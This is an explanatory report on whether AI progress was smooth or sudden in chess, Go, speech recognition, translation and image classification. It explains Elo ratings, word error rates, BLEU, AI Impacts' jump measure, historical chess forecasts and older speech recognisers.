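# When AI progress was smooth and when it jumped in chess, Go, speech recognition, translation and image classification

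## How skill is scored and what counts as a jump

Researchers have compared computers with people for decades at chess, Go, speech recognition, machine translation and image classification. On the standard contests and test sets, computers now match or surpass skilled people. Researchers recorded scores along the way, so we can plot the best result any system had reached by each date, which we call the record curve. On some stretches of the five curves, extending a straight line would have predicted the next ten years fairly well, but on others it would have failed, often around the time a new method took over.

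The research group AI Impacts gives the usual reason for caring whether AI progress is smooth or sudden in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collects historical cases of sudden technological progress. If advanced AI arrives in a jump, the group reasons, it will more likely come sooner than people predicted, surprise them and shift power between them. But whether a curve looks smooth depends a good deal on the units on its vertical axis, and the five fields use very different units.

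### Scores for players

Chess players state their strength as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system. A single rating means little by itself. What matters is the gap between two of them. If one player stands *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a 200-point gap the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points, in whatever mixture of wins and draws. The rating table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same figures: 0.76 for the higher-rated player and 0.24 for the lower when the gap is 198 to 206 points.

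The University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, derives the Elo formula from betting odds. If one player wins three quarters of her games against typical opponents, her odds are 3 to 1. If another wins only a quarter, her odds are 1 to 3. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the first player odds of 9 to 1 when they meet. Logarithms turn that division into a subtraction, so only the difference between the players' ratings matters. The US Chess Federation already sorted players into classes 200 rating points wide, so Elo set the scale to give a player one class above her opponent an expected score of about 75%, accepting that the exact figure was 75.97%.

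This makes the Elo scale convenient for record curves, because a program that gains 50 Elo points every year should always score 57% against its version from the year before, whether it plays like a beginner or a grandmaster. The scale is less reliable for comparing players who are far apart. Ratings compare players only with others in their pool, so a list of programs that mostly play each other may not line up with the human list. Predictions for very lopsided pairings also rely on extrapolation. If A beats B in 80% of games and B beats C in 80%, Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2016) gives A a 94.1% chance against C under the formula above and 95.4% under the bell-curve version that Elo seems to have proposed originally.

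Go players traditionally rank themselves by handicap instead. Amateurs start at a high kyu number and count down as they improve, so 5 kyu is stronger than 6 kyu. After 1 kyu comes 1 dan, and from there the numbers go up. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player gets on the board before play starts. A 3 kyu is four ranks below a 2 dan and needs about four stones for an even game. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* spaces these ranks 100 points apart, with 20 kyu at 100 points, 1 kyu at 2000 and 1 dan at 2100. The lowest professional rank is provisionally set at 2700, level with an amateur 7 dan, and the highest at 2940, so the professional ranks together span less than two and a half amateur ranks.

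A one-stone difference is worth more Elo points between stronger players, however. Under the federation's formula for winning chances, a 19 kyu should beat a 20 kyu in 56% of games without handicap, a 1 dan should beat a 1 kyu in 64%, and a 7 dan should beat a 6 dan in 75%. Those gaps equal about 39, 97 and 187 Elo points. The estimates that Labelle collected from Go servers and game statistics vary more widely, from around 50 Elo points per stone on one server to about 302 among professionals. A Go program that improved by one stone every year would therefore show steady progress in ranks but accelerating progress in Elo.

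### Scores for transcripts, translations and labels

For speech, the standard measure is the word error rate. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Speech recognition is scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, added and dropped words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off now" and the program writes "turn lights of now", it has dropped one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is two out of five, or 40%. In an example from a telephone call, the speaker says 13 words and the program gets six wrong, adds three and drops one, for a rate of 76.9%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. A missed "of" also counts as much as a missed "Tuesday". Researchers broadly agree that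 this is unsatisfactory, but they have not found a replacement that works for every use.

Translation is harder to score because one sentence has many good translations. BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is an inexpensive workaround. A program calculates the share of the machine's words that also occur in a human reference translation, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "the train leaves at nine tomorrow", a system that mistakenly writes "the train leaves at nine today" has shares of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, whose fourth root is 0.76, or 76 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. "The train departs at nine tomorrow" is a correct translation but scores 0, because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

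Researchers reduce this problem by pooling the counts over a whole test set, where such accidents partly cancel out. Even so, a BLEU score is better for comparing similar systems on the same text than for judging how good a single system is.

Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, and top-5 error is the percentage of images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. If the correct label is "leopard" and the system guesses jaguar, cheetah, leopard, lynx and tiger, the answer counts as right. The measure allows five guesses because a photograph often shows several things, but its label names only one of them.

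### Trends, jumps and changes of slope

A record curve can continue at its old rate, as the energies of particle accelerators did. It can jump, meaning a single advance is well above the earlier trend. Or it can change slope, so that the yearly rate is different from then on.

A trend can change slope without a jump, as the land speed record did in AI Impacts' data. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but no single car was as much as ten years ahead of a straight line through all the previous records. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when they are cold enough, had both a jump and a change of slope. One compound discovered in 1987 raised the highest working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. This report calls a break of either kind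 a regime shift when it follows a change of dominant method and the old trend stops predicting the record. A plateau is a run of years in which the record barely moves although people keep trying to improve it.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrives. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. The group calls a jump of more than ten years a moderate discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity. It has applied this measure to 38 trends, most of them outside computing.

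Most of the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* deal with the hard part, which is deciding what the old rate of progress was. The researchers assume that progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and they lean towards exponential when in doubt. They want at least two earlier points before they test a third. They keep the old rate after one surprising leap, and accept that a faster trend has begun only after two in a row. To size a jump, they take the number of years the advance would have needed at the old rate and subtract the years that passed. If a record stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once, they count no jump. A breakthrough after a long plateau can therefore feel dramatic to people in the field but still count as small.

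Because the improvement is divided by the old rate, the same improvement can be a large jump in a slow field and a trivial one in a fast field. If a new system cuts the word error rate by 4 percentage points within a year, that is a jump of 19 years if the record had been falling by 0.2 points a year, but only one year if it had been falling by 2 points a year.

This kind of calculation always produces an answer, even when the earlier trend is too ragged to extrapolate sensibly. So one of the researchers also judged, case by case, whether the trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. They call a jump robust only if it passes this test. They acknowledge that the judgment is subjective, but without it the list would fill up with apparent jumps that were only noise.

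### The choice of scale

The table shows an invented speech recogniser whose errors halve every two years. The last column shows how often it would get a 20-word sentence entirely right, assuming errors on different words are independent.

| Year | Word error rate | Fall in percentage points | Share of errors removed | Perfect 20-word sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | – | – | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 32 | half | 0.04% |
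| 4 | 16% | 16 | half | 3% |
| 6 | 8% | 8 | half | 19% |
| 8 | 4% | 4 | half | 44% |

The same system's progress looks different depending on how it is measured. On a logarithmic axis, its error rate is a straight line, with no jump in any year. On an ordinary percentage axis, the error rate falls sharply at first and then appears to improve more slowly. A customer who needs whole sentences without mistakes sees years of useless output followed by rapid progress.

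The jump measure has the same problem, because its result depends on how past progress is extrapolated. A straight line through the first two entries in the last column puts the system of year 4 about 133 years ahead of schedule, while an exponential curve puts it slightly behind. Something similar happens with real data. Compared with an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest warships, the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was some 400 years ahead of its time. AI Impacts reduces that to 11 or 13 years by using a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than any exponential and fits the warship data better. For the 2012 result in image recognition, the group tried the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and got less than ten years each time.

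Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, doubts that any one scale is correct for all purposes. She points out that progress that slows down by one measure always speeds up by some other. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises linearly. Progress in machine translation seemed to her to have slowed in percentage accuracy, but she thought a point gained at around 90% arguably helped users far more than a point gained at around 30%. It is sensible to choose the scale for a reason before looking for jumps, and to trust a jump more if it still appears on a different scale.

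### How records mislead

Even on a well-chosen scale, a curve of record scores can show breaks that don't reflect any change in the systems. The most common cause is a change of test set. The speech systems of about 2023 that Jurafsky and Martin list got 1.4% of words wrong on cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% at dinner parties with distant microphones. Joining an old record for telephone calls to a new one for audiobooks would therefore show a large fall in errors even if the systems had not improved. The curve can also appear to go backwards when a field has nearly solved one test and moves to a harder one.

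Faster hardware can also make the top rating jump, because a chess program plays better on a faster computer even if its code hasn't changed. This happens when the maintainers of a rating list move every program to new machines in the same year. To account for hardware, Grace measures total progress and subtracts an estimate of how much came from faster machines, so the result depends on how accurate that estimate is.

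When a curve has few points, a calculated jump, or the lack of one, may mean little. A straight line fits any two points exactly, and a third will nearly always miss it. Annual contests are especially prone to this problem because a contest in its third year has only two earlier results to set the trend.

Progress curves also flatten as systems approach the best possible score. An error rate cannot fall below zero, and in practice it stops higher, because test sets contain wrong labels and recordings that even careful listeners hear differently. If 2% of the labels in a test are wrong, a flawless system will have an error rate of about 2%. A drop from 4% to 3% then removes half of the avoidable errors, although on a chart it looks as if progress is running out.

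Thresholds, such as beating the champion, probably cause the most confusion because newspapers report them. Crossing one is a yes-or-no event, so steady progress can look like a jump. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year while the champion's rating stays the same. When the program is 200 points behind, it should win 24% of single games, ignoring draws, but only 9% of best-of-five matches. Eight years later, it is 200 points ahead and should win 91% of those matches. Longer matches exaggerate a rating gap, and Labelle calculates that a best-of-five nearly doubles it for closely matched players. The public therefore sees a run of defeats and then a run of victories, even though the program improved at a constant rate.

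Gradual progress in one record can also produce a real jump in another that has a threshold for entry. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the speed at which a military load could cross the ocean to 351 years ahead of trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they entered this record only once they could fly far enough.

In all five fields, researchers guide their work by what they can measure, and Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about. A speech recogniser's transcription of a fixed set of recordings, for example, is much easier to score than the range of rooms, accents and microphones it can cope with.

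### Neural networks

Neural networks later changed all five records. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that it learns from examples. The name comes from a simplified model of a nerve cell from 1943, though Jurafsky and Martin (2020), in an earlier draft of their textbook, note that modern language processing no longer draws on biology. A network's units are arranged in layers, and a "deep" network has many layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer to the next layer. Training, as Gardos (2026) explains in *Neural Networks I*, means finding weights that minimise a loss, a number for how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* describes as a series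 of small steps in whichever direction reduces the loss most steeply. Suppose a network has a single weight, its output is the weight times the input, and the correct answer for an input of 2 is 6. With a weight of 1 the output is 2, which is too low, so the weight needs to rise. One step might raise it to 1.8, for an output of 3.6, and the next to 2.28, for an output of 4.56, and so on towards a weight of 3. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and the training program adjusts all of them at every step, over a great many examples. The finished network's performance therefore depends heavily on how many examples its makers have collected and how much computing they can afford.

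## Chess from the 1950s to 2008

Chess has the smoothest record of the five fields. In about 1957 the best program played like a beginner, with a rating of around 800, and by 2006 a program had a higher rating than any human had ever reached. Between those years, the best program's rating rose by 40 to 50 Elo points a year. The basic method hardly changed. Programs searched through possible moves, and faster computers let them search further ahead, which made them stronger by a fairly predictable amount.

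### How a classical engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that picks moves. It starts by listing every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. These moves form a game tree, in which each level, called a ply, is one move by one player. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues built Deep Thought, the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game. Their 1990 paper, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, gives about 38 moves for a typical position. At that rate, a tree eight plies deep ends in 38^8 positions, or about 4.3 trillion.

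The engine cannot follow every line to checkmate, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. Programmers wrote this function by hand until neural networks replaced it much later. It mostly adds up the values of the pieces. *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The function then adds or subtracts smaller amounts for features such as an exposed king or a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop. Deep Thought's function had about 120 adjustable numbers like these, which its makers tuned automatically on 900 games between masters.

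The engine then works backwards from these scores. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and Black has two replies to each. After A, the replies lead to positions worth +3 and +5 pawns to White. Black will choose the first, so A is worth +3. After B, the replies lead to +1 and +9, so B is worth only +1 and White should play A. This procedure is called minimax. It assumes that each side picks its best move, and the engine repeats it at every level of the tree.

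Much of that work is unnecessary. Once the engine has calculated that A is worth +3 and that Black's first reply to B leads to +1, it can drop B without examining the other reply, because B is worth at most +1. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leads to the same choice as the full search. It saves the most work when the engine examines the best moves first. In the best case, it reduces the number of positions to about the square root of the original number. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 38, and searching eight plies requires examining only 1.7 million positions.

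Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes the horizon effect. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a protected pawn, the engine counts the pawn as won because the search ends before the queen is recaptured. Engines therefore keep following captures until the position is quiet. They also store the positions they have already scored, since different move orders often lead to the same position. Later engines saved more time by searching unpromising moves less deeply, although they sometimes miss a good move that looked bad at first. Regan estimates that, with these savings, searching another ply multiplies the search time by less than 2.

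### From speed to depth to Elo

Each additional ply multiplies the work, so exponential growth in computer speed produces steady growth in search depth. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, or 135 million in three minutes, which is enough for ten full plies if each ply multiplies the work by six. A machine six times as fast would reach eleven. David Levy, a Scottish international master, and the computer scientist Monty Newborn used the same sixfold rule in their 1991 book on computer chess.

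Grace describes tests from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other. The versions differed only in how deep they searched. Between ratings of 1400 and 2000, each extra ply (one move by one player) added about 200 Elo points. Above 2000, or about seven plies, the gain per ply shrank. Newborn later tested deeper searches and found a similar decline.

The rate at which the gain shrinks is less clear. *Computer Chess* (1994), an article by L. Stephen Coles in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, cites about 100 points per ply above master level (a rating of 2200). An extra ply takes a sixfold speed-up, or about 2.6 doublings, so doubling the speed would add 77 points to a weaker program's rating and 39 to a strong one's. The second figure fits later experience, which Grace's *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) puts at 30 to 60 points per doubling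 of hardware.

Levy and Newborn thought each extra ply might keep adding the full 200 points for longer, because between 1978 and 1989 the best programs had gained about 200 points for every ply that faster hardware added. Grace objects that this is hard to believe, because it would mean that eleven years of work on software had added almost nothing.

The chart in Moravec (1998), *Figure from ROBOT*, shows the record rating rising from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. If each extra ply multiplies that number by 6, machines gained nine plies. The first six, at 200 points each, would lift a program from 800 to 2000, and the other three, at 100 points each, would lift it to 2300. The remaining 400 points or so would have to come from other sources, such as better evaluation and more selective search. This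 rough calculation probably overstates hardware's contribution, because none of these tests measured a ply's value below 1400, and Grace very roughly estimates that hardware accounts for about half of all progress in chess.

Many early programmers wanted computers to reason about moves as people do, rather than rely on searching deeper. Hsu and colleagues write that engineers who cared only about results took over in the 1970s, once it was clear that a program's rating rose almost linearly with search depth. After that, teams competed for time on the fastest computers or built their own chess chips.

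### Forty to fifty points a year

Coles plotted the ratings of the best programs from the 1950s to the early 1990s and found a gain of about 40 points a year. The early ratings in such charts are unreliable because programs then played few rated games against people, and their programmers often estimated the ratings afterwards.

The rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) is a more reliable source from 1984 onward. It is based on thousands of games that programs played against each other at tournament speed on standard computers. The top program had 1827 points at the end of 1985 and 2935 at the end of 2007, an average gain of 50 a year. A straight line through the 1985 and 1995 figures would have predicted 2881 for 2007, which is too low by about one year's progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on the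 list from 1984 to 2018.

Progress was less smooth from year to year. The record gained only 17 points in the two years after 2003, then 94 in 2006 alone. The list also reflects both better software and faster hardware, because the association moved to faster computers every few years. But from 2001 to 2007 all the year-end leaders ran on the same type of 1200 MHz processor, so the record's rise of 226 points over that period, or 38 a year, must have come from software.

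### Forecasts of the champion's defeat

An observer could have estimated long in advance when a computer would beat the world chess champion by extending a straight line through programs' record ratings. According to Hsu and colleagues, a program first reached the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966. The record passed 2000 in 1979 and 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought stood at 2552 in 1990. They put the highest rating of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, at about 2900. A line through the 1966 and 1979 ratings rises by 38 points a year and reaches 2900 in 2002. Using the 1983 rating instead of the 1979 one moves that date to 2000, and using the 1990 rating moves it to 1998. Deep Blue, which IBM developed from Deep Thought, beat Kasparov in 1997, five years before the date given by the 1979 line.

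Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the most famous forecast before there was any trend to extrapolate. At a conference in 1957, and in print the next year, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. For that to happen, the best program would have had to gain roughly 200 rating points a year, about five times the rate at which programs later improved. Simon told Coles that he had expected far more people to work on the problem, and that the forecast still held if one counted ten years' worth of effort. After Deep Blue's victory, he wrote in an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*) that he would make the same predictions again in an equivalent position.

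Levy recalls in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) that he beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy won the decisive match in Toronto in 1978 by 3½ to 1½ against Chess 4.7, the leading program of the day.

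The trend had favored Levy. A program rating that started at 1500 in 1966 and rose 40 points a year would have been 1980 by 1978, when Levy's rating was about 2380. A player rated 400 points higher should score 91%, so the program did rather well to take 30% of the points instead of the expected 9%. The same trend reaches a rating of 2380 in 1988. In 1989, Deep Thought beat Levy in all four games of a match.

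Levy was too pessimistic about chess programs. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him guessing in 1973 that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The title requires a rating of 2400, which the program Hitech passed in 1988. In a 1979 interview, Levy said he now expected a computer to become champion eventually.

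Specialists in the 1980s still disagreed widely about when, or whether, a machine would beat the best human at chess. A panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether it would ever happen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Two years later, Levy extrapolated from the 1967 to 1985 ratings and arrived at 1994. The newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley, 1993) reports this forecast and a survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 computer championship. Their average answer was 2005, leaving out those who said never, and the median was about 2000. Levy himself answered 2014, twenty years later than the date he had extrapolated.

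In 1990 two teams with roots at Carnegie Mellon drew opposite conclusions about the value of deeper search. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, and his colleagues ran many games between versions of the program and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues planned a machine a thousand times as fast as Deep Thought, expected it to reach a rating of 3400 and thought it might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. A thousandfold speed-up adds nearly four plies of search, so a gain of 800 points assumes about 200 points per ply, the value Thompson had measured for much weaker programs. At 100 points per ply, the new machine would have reached just under 3000. The team of three also could not finish the thousand-processor machine by 1992. Regan places Deep Blue's eventual strength between the two predictions.

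The table compares these forecasts with the year of Kasparov's defeat.

| Made in | Forecast | Predicted year | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell's judgment | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1979 | Straight line from 1966 | 2002 | 5 years late |
| 1983 | Straight line from 1966 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1986 | Levy's line through 1967–1985 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Average of 43 specialists | 2005 | 8 years late |
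| 1990 | Straight line from 1966 | 1998 | 1 year late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues, from planned speed | 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt's judgment | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |
| 1994 | Coles's line | 1997 | none |

The forecasters who departed from the line had sensible technical reasons. Hyatt, who wrote the former computer champion Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the 1989 survey. He chose a later date after struggling for years to teach his program whether an isolated passed pawn (one with no enemy pawn in its way and no friendly pawn beside it) was a strength or a weakness in a given position. A person could usually tell, but the program could not search deep enough to find out. Coles thought parallel hardware might bring the victory forward to 1994, earlier than his own line predicted, but he also warned that progress could flatten if some resource ran short.

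The trend lines look better in hindsight than they could have at the time, since nobody in 1979 knew that the trend would last. They also predict a machine's rating rather than the date it will beat the champion in a match, which can come some years before or after its rating overtakes his.

### Deep Blue as a crossed threshold

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, becoming the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. The win is hard to see on the curve of record computer ratings, although newspapers widely treated it as a turning point. Moravec's chart puts Deep Blue at a little over 2700, which Regan notes is below the line through its predecessors.

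Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine by 4 to 2 in 1996, so the machine went from a clear loss to a narrow win in fifteen months. Regan had a much later engine, Rybka 3, analyse the moves in each match, and used a statistical model to turn their quality into a rating. Deep Blue was rated 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, with margins of error of about 200 points either way, and Kasparov about 2600 both times. These ratings give no sign of a leap in 1997, but IBM had upgraded the machine heavily between the matches, and margins that wide could hide a real improvement. The method may also favour computers, because it partly measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's.

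Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 would be expected from a player 58 Elo points stronger than Kasparov, but a slightly weaker player could easily get it too, so the win also did not prove that Deep Blue was the better player. Levy (1997) compared the result with extrapolations from search speed and yearly progress and concluded that Deep Blue clearly belonged among the top four players in the world, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

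Deep Blue ran on special chess chips, and ordinary computers took several more years to reach its level. In 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a program running on a phone, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in South America, and its moves had a rating of 2905 by Regan's method.

### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman. The period runs from a 1957 program rated about 800 to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's record of 2851 and the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The average gain was 43 points a year.

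The start and end dates of the crossing are both somewhat uncertain. The 1957 rating comes from Moravec's chart, and AI Impacts could not find his source. Coles's chart has a machine above 1000 as early as about 1950, which would make the crossing longer. The 2006 rating comes from the SSDF's list, which is based mostly on games between programs, although the SSDF adjusted its scale in 2000 using games against people. AI Impacts prefers ratings to Deep Blue's 1997 victory as an end point because winning one match does not show that a player is stronger overall. Counting to 1997 would still give about 40 years.

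In her 2015 essay, Grace offers chess as a counterexample to the argument that an AI as clever as an ordinary person will very soon be as clever as a genius, because human brains differ so little. Chess programs spent decades beating gradually better players. But she also gives a very rough calculation, which suggests that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points, several times what a chess engine gains from doubled hardware. If general AI scaled more like brains than like chess engines, it might cross the human range faster.

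### The step of 2008

The largest irregularity on the SSDF list came at the end of this period, when the record rose 303 points in a year, from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 at the end of 2008. At the average rate since 1984, about 57 points a year, this gain would have taken a little over five years. AI Impacts therefore counts it as a four-year jump, which is well below its ten-year cut-off but noticeable on such a regular curve.

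The association replaced its seven-year-old computers with machines that had twice the clock speed, four processor cores instead of one and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points. In the same update, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from an older version of Rybka.

The association later tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old computers as well, which separates the effect of the engine from that of the hardware. It scored 3066 there, according to ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, which was 141 points more than the older Rybka. On the new computers it scored 161 points higher still. So a little under half of the increase came from the engine and the rest from the hardware, though the result on the old computers is based on only 190 games and could be off by about 50 points either way.

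Other rating lists confirm that the engine itself was much stronger. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) adjust thinking times to match one reference processor, so a tester's new computer should not raise the ratings. After almost 500 games, Banks (2008) reported in *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (15-08-2008)* that Rybka 3 was about 110 points above its predecessor and 160 above its nearest competitor. Grace found a large rise at about the same time on a third list, the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), which had not changed its hardware either. Nine months later, Rybka 3 still led the CCRL single-processor list by about 100 points, according to *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (2009).

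The hardware part of the step mostly came from how the SSDF list recorded progress. Computers had improved every year since 2001, but the list took in all of that improvement at once. The software part was a real advance by one team, but 141 points is less than three years of ordinary progress on the list, so on its own it would have been a jump of under two years. Rybka 3 was still a classical engine that searched a game tree and scored positions with a hand-written function. It did not start a faster trend. The top rating on the SSDF list barely moved for the next five years, and at the end of 2013 it was 3241, within ten points of where the old rate of 50 a year would have put it.

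## Speech recognition from the 1980s to today

Speech recognisers, like chess programs, kept one basic design for about three decades. Researchers improved this design, which dates from the late 1970s, with more training data and computing power and many refinements. In 2011 a team at Microsoft replaced one component with a deep neural network and cut the errors on telephone conversations by a third. This looks like a clear jump when compared with a similar system using the old component, but it is much harder to see in the record of lowest error rates over time, because more elaborate systems of the old kind had already reached lower error rates in 2004.

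### How the old recognisers worked

A recogniser of this kind first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech gives 100 frames. The system reduces each frame to 13 numbers that describe its mix of frequencies, then combines them with the numbers from neighbouring frames.

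A hidden Markov model represents the order and timing of the sounds. A dictionary spells each word as a string of phones, the basic sounds of a language, and the model divides each phone into states, typically three for its beginning, middle and end. "Cat" has three phones and therefore nine states. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, each with a certain probability. If someone takes 0.4 seconds to say "cat", the program divides 40 frames among the nine states, and slower speech puts more frames in each. The states are called "hidden" because the program has to infer them from the sound.

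To do that, it needs to know how well each frame fits each state. This was the job of the Gaussian mixtures. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and a mixture adds up several of them. For a state *s* and a frame described by the numbers *x*, the score is

p(x | s) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

where each N is a bell curve and the weights w add up to 1. Different curves can cover different ways of making the same sound, such as a high voice and a low one. The score is high when *x* resembles the frames that belonged to state *s* in the training recordings. Phones also sound different next to different neighbours, so designers gave each phone separate states for each context and pooled the contexts that sounded alike. That left thousands of states, each with its own mixture.

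Sound alone cannot settle every word. "House for sale" and "house four sale" sound the same, so the recogniser also needs a language model, which scores strings of words by how likely people are to use them. The usual kind estimated the probability of each word from the two or three words before it. The recogniser then looked for the word string W with the highest product of two probabilities:

P(sound | W) × P(W)

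The first comes from the hidden Markov model and its Gaussian mixtures, and the second from the language model. If both strings fit the sound equally well but the language model rates "house for sale" a thousand times as likely, the program writes "for".

### Steady falls on changing tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested speech recognisers since 1987, largely for research programmes run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account of these tests, explains that programme managers generally set a harder task once researchers had made substantial progress on the current one. The first tests used a small vocabulary and a restricted grammar. From about 1992 the tests used recordings of people reading newspaper articles aloud, and from 1995 they used recordings of radio and television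 news.

Within each task, errors fell quickly. The best system got 27% of words wrong in a 1995 trial on a radio business programme. For broadcast news more generally, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives error rates of 16.2% for 1997 and 13.5% for 1998. The 1998 winner needed about 2,000 hours of computing for every hour of audio, but the best system limited to ten hours per hour of audio had an error rate of 16.1%, about the same as the previous year's best result without a time limit.

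Telephone conversation was much harder to recognize, because people hesitate, correct themselves and trail off. The standard test material was Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on a set topic. A 1995 paper quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) reported that error rates had been around 70% until shortly before, and that its improvements had lowered them to about 50%. An IBM system reached 43% in 1995, and Cambridge University reached 19.3% in NIST's 2000 evaluation.

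DARPA then paid for a large effort from 2002 to 2004. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that the best error rate on the 2003 test fell from 20.4% to 16.1% within a year, thanks to better training methods and about ten times as much training speech. A rival team, Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), cut its error rate by 22.8% in a year, to 13.5% on a different set of calls.

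After that, the record for telephone conversation hardly moved for years. Saon and colleagues regard 2004, when IBM won the evaluation with an error rate of 15.2%, as the height of the Gaussian-mixture systems. The plateau is partly due to a lack of measurements. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, NIST last tested telephone speech in 2004 and then turned to meetings, with the last round in 2009. DARPA's programme had also ended, so fewer people were trying to beat the record.

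### Moore's extrapolations

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), the British speech researcher Roger Moore tried to estimate how much training speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. He used results for broadcast news published by Lori Lamel and colleagues. In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0% with 140 hours. The fall was roughly linear in the logarithm of the hours, at about 4.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take almost five more tenfold increases, or about 10 million hours of speech.

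Moore estimated that near-zero error would take 3 to 10 million hours of speech on this data set and 600,000 to 800,000 on a later one. By his rough count, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still get 10 to 20% of words wrong. Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be enough and the field needed a new approach that would change the slope of the line.

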